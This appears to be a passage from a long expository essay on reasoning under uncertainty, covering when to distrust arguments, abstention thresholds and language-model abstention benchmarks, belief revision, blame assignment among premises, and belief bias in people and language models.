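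P(X|not A) is harder to estimate. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so this number should reflect whatever else we know about X. An engineer could look up how often bridges have collapsed after someone found a mistake in their design calculations, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. The 10⁻² above is an assumption. Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ in their example, which makes the answer about 10⁻⁶.

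One can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. Ord and colleagues consider the Large Hadron Collider, with 6.5 billion lives at stake and an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The product P(X|not A)P(not A) must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 10⁻⁴, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, which they argue nobody should assume without a further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider, but no record of human error could justify that much confidence in an argument.

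Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, but when an argument gives 10⁻⁹, almost any other estimate is higher, so doubt usually raises it. Ord and colleagues also argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

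Independent arguments reduce the doubt, because all of them would have to fail to leave the conclusion without support. The collider's safety analysis gave three. The first was that black holes would decay. The second was that if they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones. The third was that even if they neither decayed nor kept their charge, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars showed that the black holes would consume the Earth too slowly to matter.

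The same formula improves Chow's rule. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its conclusion, but a test of the input suggests a 20 percent chance that the situation is outside the model's domain of validity, where the model is right only half the time. The probability that the conclusion is right is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so the system should abstain even though the model's own figure is above the threshold.

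### Whether language models abstain

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess too often because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. They propose stating in each question that a wrong answer loses L points. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is Chow's threshold with c = 1/(1 + L). A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9.

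When Kalai and colleagues told their four models the threshold, without the consistency check, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Newer models answer more factual questions correctly and guess less often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answers 79 percent of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score well above zero. With a penalty of 9, it would still score below zero, though models aren't required to meet that standard on this test.

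The same test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it fails to answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4 percent, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8 percent. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining nearly every hard question, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy.

A model can also abstain often without following a threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

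### Questions with false premises

A threshold on a model's confidence is a poor way to detect questions that have no right answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on real users' questions, half of which assumed something false. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58 at separating the two halves. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones.

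Reasoning at length helps models only a little in challenging false claims. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions and requests built from about 13,000 claims. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims. They did worse when a user expressed more certainty.

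The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57 percent of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of those cases, it then introduced a small factual error, built on it and reached a coherent but false conclusion.

Earlier work found that training models to reason could make them abstain from answering less often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) included questions such as how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two models trained to reason abstained 24 percent less on average than their ordinary counterparts, and often invented the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but still fail to abstain.

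The wording of a question also affects how often models make things up. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models did so 33 percent of the time when asked what a non-existent concept means, but only 16 percent of the time when asked whether it exists. A system could therefore ask first whether a concept exists. However, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

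A general instruction to be suspicious has a similar drawback. When Wagner told a model to check the premises of each question, it challenged sound premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57 percent. The share of challenges that were justified tripled when a separate detector, trained on the model's internal states, chose which questions should get the instruction. The detector scored only about 0.7 on real users' questions, but it used information that the model's stated confidence did not contain.

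## Learning which premise or rule to distrust

A detector like Wagner's learns from questions that people have already labelled. A robot more often discovers an error when one of its conclusions fails, and must then work out what to change.

### What a failed prediction refutes

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never refute a hypothesis in isolation, because physicists need many other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, including assumptions about their instruments. If the prediction fails, they know only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all of a person's beliefs. He argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, even the laws of logic. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

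Astronomers have twice had to choose between doubting Newton's laws and doubting their list of planets, and logic allowed either choice both times. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws and the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, supposed that there was another planet and calculated its position. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury was straying too, and he again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, so this time the fault lay in Newton's law of gravity.

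The observation that contradicts a conclusion can also be wrong, as when a badly connected cable made neutrinos appear to travel faster than light.

### Giving up the least entrenched belief

Makinson, who described the paradox of the preface, also helped to found the formal study of how to give up beliefs. His 1985 theory with Carlos Alchourrón and Peter Gärdenfors is known as AGM, after their initials. It describes how a reasoner should accept a new fact that contradicts what it believes:

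1. Remove beliefs until the rest no longer imply that the new fact is false.
2. Add the new fact.
3. Draw the consequences.

The first step should remove as little as possible, but there are usually several ways to do this. Suppose a driver believes that the battery is charged, that the tank has fuel, and that a car with both will start when the key turns. The driver turns the key and nothing happens. Dropping any one of the three beliefs restores consistency.

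The reasoner chooses among them by ranking its beliefs by entrenchment, which is how unwilling it is to give them up, and dropping the least entrenched. A driver who filled the tank this morning but has not checked the battery for years will drop the belief that the battery is charged. If the driver also believes that the headlights are bright and that bright headlights mean a charged battery, the driver must drop one of those beliefs too, because together they imply that the battery is charged. If p implies q, the ranking must also make q at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can consistently reject q and keep p.

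AGM specifies how to use a ranking of beliefs but not where to get one, and the original theory does not specify how the ranking should change after a revision. A bad ranking leads to bad revisions. Le Verrier in effect ranked Newton's laws above his list of planets, so he proposed unseen planets to explain orbital anomalies. He was right about Uranus but wrong about Mercury. Schiaparelli's designers in effect ranked the attitude estimate above everything else, so the software never discarded it.

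### Dividing the blame by probability

With probabilities, a reasoner can suspect several premises at once without deleting any of them. Suppose the robot in the corridor assigns probability 0.99 to the premise that its map shows the door in the right place, and 0.90 to the premise that its wheels slip by no more than 1 percent. The two premises are independent, and together they imply that the robot will stop in front of a door 20 m away. Suppose it then learns only that at least one of them is false.

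1. Both premises are true with probability 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, so at least one is false with probability 0.109.
2. The map is wrong with probability 0.01. Given that something is wrong, this rises to 0.01/0.109, or about 0.09.
3. The premise about the wheels is false with probability 0.10, which rises to 0.10/0.109, or about 0.92.

The two results add up to slightly more than 1 because both premises may be false.

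If the robot finds itself facing a wall, it learns that at least one premise is false. It also gets evidence about which one, because some false premises lead to true conclusions more often than others. For example, a wrong map might always leave the robot facing a wall, while slippery wheels might do so only 5 percent of the time because the doorway is wide.

| What is false | Probability beforehand | Chance of facing a wall | Product |
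|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 0.009 | 1 | 0.00900 |
| Wheels only | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.00495 |
| Both | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00100 |

The products add up to 0.01495. Cases where the map is wrong account for 0.01 of that, or 67 percent, and cases where the wheels are slipping too much account for 0.00595, or 40 percent. The map is now the more likely fault, although beforehand it was only a tenth as likely to be wrong. To assign blame well, a system has to know what effects each fault would have as well as how common it is.

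A second test that shares one of the premises can show which premise is probably false. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the robot reaches a door only if both premises are true. After failing to reach the first door, it tries a door in another building with the same wheels and a different map that is also 99 percent reliable. If it fails again, either the wheels are at fault (0.10) or the wheels are fine and both maps are wrong (0.90 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00009), so the probability that the wheels are at fault is 0.999. If it reaches the second door, the wheels are fine and the first map must be wrong.

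### Learning where a rule fails

Sometimes the culprit is a rule that works in some situations and not in others. The system should then keep the rule and learn its scope, which it can do from a record of its own failures:

1. Each time it applies the rule, it stores the inputs, the conclusion and whatever it can observe about the situation.
2. When it learns the outcome, it marks the conclusion true or false.
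3. If the conclusion was false, it checks the inputs. It counts the failure against the rule only if the inputs were true.
4. From these records it learns to predict, for a new situation, how likely the rule is to fail.
5. It applies the rule only where that probability is low enough.

Suppose a weather station has used the rule "falling pressure brings rain" 200 times, with correct pressure readings, and has recorded the wind each time.

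| Wind | Uses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| East | 80 | 40 | 50% |

If an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as 0.1, a station following Chow's rule would forecast rain in a west wind and abstain in an east wind. Over another 200 similar days, it would expect 6 errors and 80 abstentions, a total loss of 14. The expected loss would be 46 if it forecast rain every day and 20 if it always abstained.

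The station can identify an east wind as one of the rule's endless qualifications without anyone having to think of it or explain why it matters. But it can identify only conditions that depend on something it records. If the rule fails near the coast and the records don't include location, the failures will look random. These records also don't show whether the rule holds in a north wind.

### Discarded conclusions are never tested

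A system can detect that it trusts a rule too much, because it keeps using the rule and the failures accumulate. If it trusts a rule too little, it stops using it and gets no further evidence about whether the rule works. A filter that wrongly rejects a sensor therefore discards the readings that would reveal the mistake, as happened on Hakuto-R once the filter had excluded the rangefinder.

Suppose a system meets 1,000 kinds of situation and stops using a rule in any kind where the rule's first two conclusions are both wrong. The rule is right 95 percent of the time in every kind. The chance that its first two conclusions are both wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, so the system will wrongly discard the rule in two or three kinds. The system will find nothing in its later records to correct this, and its overall error rate will look excellent because that rate counts only the conclusions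 the system accepted.

Discarded conclusions are easy to check when the outcomes can be observed whatever the system does. The weather station can keep deriving forecasts in an east wind without publishing them, and compare them with the rain gauge. Checking is harder for a bank, because if it refuses a loan it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. It can find out only by lending to a few applicants whom its rule rejects, and accepting some losses. A lander gets only one landing, so its designers have to test the discarded conclusions in simulation, where the results are only as good as the model of the terrain.

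### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Every method so far picks the fault from a list of premises and rules, which may not include the real one. Suppose the robot's reasoning also depends on its having started from a known point, but nobody listed this premise, which is false with probability 0.05. If the robot learns only that something is wrong, it will assign a probability of 0.92 to its wheels being at fault. Including the missing premise lowers this to 0.65.

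*Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as a general problem for any reasoner smaller than the world that contains it. Learning theorists often assume *realizability*, meaning that the learner assigns the true hypothesis a nonzero probability, but a physical reasoner usually can't justify that assumption.

Some guarantees hold even when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. If a learner gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and updates by Bayes' rule, the probability it assigns to any series of events is at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis assigns. That fraction stays the same however long the series is, so in the long run the learner predicts about as well as its best hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the learner's beliefs can still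 swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match real frequencies, and it may be badly wrong about hidden quantities and about what causes what.

For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a rule, that it fails in one third of cases or that it fails in two thirds, and starts with even odds. The rule actually fails half the time, at random. Each failure doubles the odds in favour of "two thirds", and each success halves them. When failures are ahead by 10, the learner thinks "two thirds" is 1,024 times as likely as "one third". When successes are later ahead by 10, it is equally confident in "one third". Failures and successes keep overtaking each other, so the learner never settles on either hypothesis, and most of the time it is nearly certain of something false.

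The learner could discover that neither hypothesis fits. In 300 cases the rule will fail about 150 times, whereas the hypotheses predict about 100 and 200 failures, give or take 8. The learner would then know it needs a new hypothesis, but not which one. Adding "something else is going on" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the learner can only score a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to events.

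### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People have a ready way to decide when to distrust an argument, which is to look at whether they believe its conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured how strongly this affects judgments of validity. They gave students short passages containing two premises, told them to assume that everything in the passage was true, and asked whether a conclusion followed. One set of premises was that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Two of the possible conclusions were:

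- Some cigarettes are not addictive. (This follows, but it is hard to believe.)
- Some addictive things are not cigarettes. (This is plainly true, but it doesn't follow, because expensive cigarettes might be the only addictive things.)

The table shows the percentage of people who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
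|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, people accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. In the second, a group that saw only the bare premises gave similar answers, which showed that the prose passages had not caused the effect. In the third, the instructions stressed that people should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed, but belief still strongly affected their answers. Logic also had an effect, since people in every experiment accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when they were valid.

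Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations for why logic has more effect when the conclusion is unbelievable. The first is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. The second is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and so accept a believable one as long as the premises don't contradict it. Evans and colleagues raised a third possibility, that their materials were unbalanced, because raters had placed the "true" conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the "false" ones only about a point below the middle.

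Careless acceptance can't be the whole explanation. *Necessity possibility and belief*, a later study with three experiments, compared unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones and found that people tended to reject the unbelievable ones for every kind of syllogism. They were also more willing to accept believable conclusions.

If selective scrutiny is even partly right, people examine the arguments they dislike and leave bad arguments for their existing beliefs unchecked. This filter hides its errors in the opposite way from the weather station's. A bad argument does no harm while its conclusion is true, but the same form of argument becomes harmful when people use it on a subject where they have no beliefs to guide them.

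### The same bias in language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms about familiar categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that two of the models accepted, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
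|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 |

When the models answered immediately, they rejected about two in five valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, much as people do. Writing out the steps removed most of the bias.

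To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity when it was about to answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". They did the same for "true" and "false". The two differences had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction and 0 means unrelated. Two comparison concepts scored between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the true–false difference to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. The bias was stronger in models where the two differences were more alike, and separating them reduced the bias and improved accuracy. These models seem to represent validity partly as truth.

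Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found belief bias in 12 of 14 models. Accuracy was on average 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 in the weakest. The larger gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 "agreeing" problems were invalid and 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones were valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 78 percent of the first group right and 26 percent of the second, a gap of 52 points.

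Another problem is that small test sets can make an unbiased system look biased. A public competition in 2026 ranked systems by their accuracy on syllogisms, with a penalty based on how much content swayed their answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with about 48 problems of each type, a completely unbiased system with 98 percent accuracy would show a bias of about 2.3 points on average by chance alone, enough to cut its score by more than half. In the main English task, only four entries showed a bias larger than chance would explain. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a milder penalty, multiplying accuracy by one minus the gap, so a chance gap of 2.3 points would lower the score by only about 2 points.

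Kartáč and colleagues entered a system built like LogicLM, in which a small language model translates each argument into formulas and a separate prover checks whether it is valid. Compared with letting the model answer directly, this raised accuracy on held-out validation problems from 84 to 96 percent and cut the content effect from 14.7 to 2.3 points. When the same model had to work out the proof from its own formulas, the effect rose to 20.2 points. About half of the system's 21 validation errors were mistakes in the answer key. For example, the key marked a valid argument as invalid when its conclusion was that all birds are flightless.

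A prover ignores belief, which is appropriate for judging validity but not for deciding what to believe. It would accept, for example, that Anne is in Stockholm but not in Sweden. The preference for form that Ozeki and colleagues found in models extends to inferring "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie" from "you are obliged to tell the truth". This inference is valid in standard logics of obligation, but hardly anyone accepts it in conversation. On average, the models rejected such inferences less than half the time. Ordinary models told to think step by step often matched everyday judgment better than reasoning models built from the same base.

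Prior belief also affects how models revise their conclusions. The gap that Sadhu and colleagues found between supporting and defeating facts is a form of confirmation bias. It appeared in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, and for most models it was stronger with default rules than with simple inheritance from a category to its members.

### Rejecting an argument because its conclusion is incredible

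The students were wrong to deny that the conclusion about cigarettes followed from the premises. They would have been right to say "it follows, so one of the premises must be false", because some cheap things are addictive. The philosopher G. E. Moore defended this kind of reply against sceptics. He held up a pencil and argued that if David Hume's principles about knowledge were correct, he could not know that the pencil existed. But he did know it, so at least one of the principles was false. He considered himself more certain that the pencil existed than that any philosophical premise was true.

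Adams's bound shows that consistency can require such a reply. Someone who has good grounds for giving the conclusion of a valid argument a probability of 0.01 must assign the premises uncertainties that add up to at least 0.99. If there are five premises, one or more must have an uncertainty of at least 0.198, even if each looked safe on its own and the person doesn't know which one it is.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a broader distrust in an essay on "epistemic learned helplessness". He described reading unorthodox accounts of ancient history and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in this field, his finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true, and that he did better to ignore the arguments and trust the expert consensus.

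This is sound when arguments for false claims are nearly as persuasive as those for true ones. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.01, and a listener finds 90 percent of the arguments for true claims convincing but also 80 percent of those for false ones. Hearing a convincing argument should raise the listener's probability only to about 0.011. A specialist who also finds 90 percent of the arguments for true claims convincing, but just 5 percent of those for false ones, should move to about 0.15 if convinced by the same argument.

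But a person who rejects every incredible conclusion will also reject the true ones. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a French Academy of Sciences prize. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, deduced from it that a round disc's shadow should have a bright spot at its centre, and took this as a reason to reject the theory. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and found the spot.

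Poisson's derivation was valid and his disbelief was natural. But his disbelief was a conclusion drawn from everyday shadows, in which the spot is far too faint to see, so it was weak evidence about a small disc in a carefully arranged beam. Moore had better grounds for believing in his pencil, because he was holding it in conditions where people recognise pencils well. Before using disbelief as evidence against a premise, a reasoner should therefore ask whether the disbelief comes from situations like the one the argument is about. If a test is as easy as Arago's, running it is better than relying on disbelief.

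### Whether a learner needs logic at all

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argued online in 2019 about whether a system should give the rules of logic any special standing if it can learn from its record where each rule works.

Kosoy judges an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it gets than the best available strategy would have. A theorist can prove limits on regret without assuming anything about the agent's inner workings. She thinks prediction belongs in a theory of agents because her methods for proving these limits rely on predictive models. She had not seen logic shown to be useful in a comparable way. She thought research on agents that try to prove theorems about one another was poorly motivated, and preferred to study agents that meet many others, see their programs and learn from the results how to reason about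 them.

Demski replied by comparing reasoning to prediction. An agent ultimately wants reward, but feedback about reward is scarce, so it also learns to predict its observations, which gives it constant feedback. Reasoning could give it further practice. An agent can set itself puzzles, check the answers and improve its ways of thinking before it needs them. He gave the example of a chess player, which can improve by thinking through imaginary games once it knows the rules. Its improvement is limited by time to think rather than by the number of real games it has played.

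He also had a reason related to assigning blame to beliefs. The MIRI essay points out that a reasoner that has not worked out what a belief implies cannot tell how much credit the belief deserves when a prediction comes true. Such a reasoner also cannot tell how much blame the belief deserves when a prediction fails.

Kosoy agreed that practising on computations an agent can check may help it with those it can't, and she sketched an agent that could do this. It has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose it learns from a few observations that part of its surroundings behaves like a certain short program, but the program is too slow to use when the agent has to make a decision. In its free time, the agent can discover that a longer, faster program gives the same answers. By thinking, it finds a program that it would have needed a huge number of observations to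 learn directly. Kosoy did not consider this a case for formal logic, because the agent proves no theorems.

She also favoured hypotheses that describe only some regularities in the world and leave the rest open. For such a learner, realizability means only that the world has some of those regularities, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring one of its hypotheses to describe the whole world correctly.

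Kosoy and Demski still disagreed about what a theory of reasoning is for. Kosoy wanted to know which agents provably do well. Demski also wanted to understand things people evidently do, such as judging how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true, even before anyone had shown that doing them improves an agent's rewards.

Whether a rule is logical matters most when a system has to decide which rule to distrust without a record of past failures. It hardly matters for a weather station that makes a forecast every day, because the station can discover that a rule is unreliable by counting how often it fails. A lander on its first descent has no such record, but its designers can still derive, before launch, that an attitude of 165 degrees and a radar echo from the ground cannot both be right.
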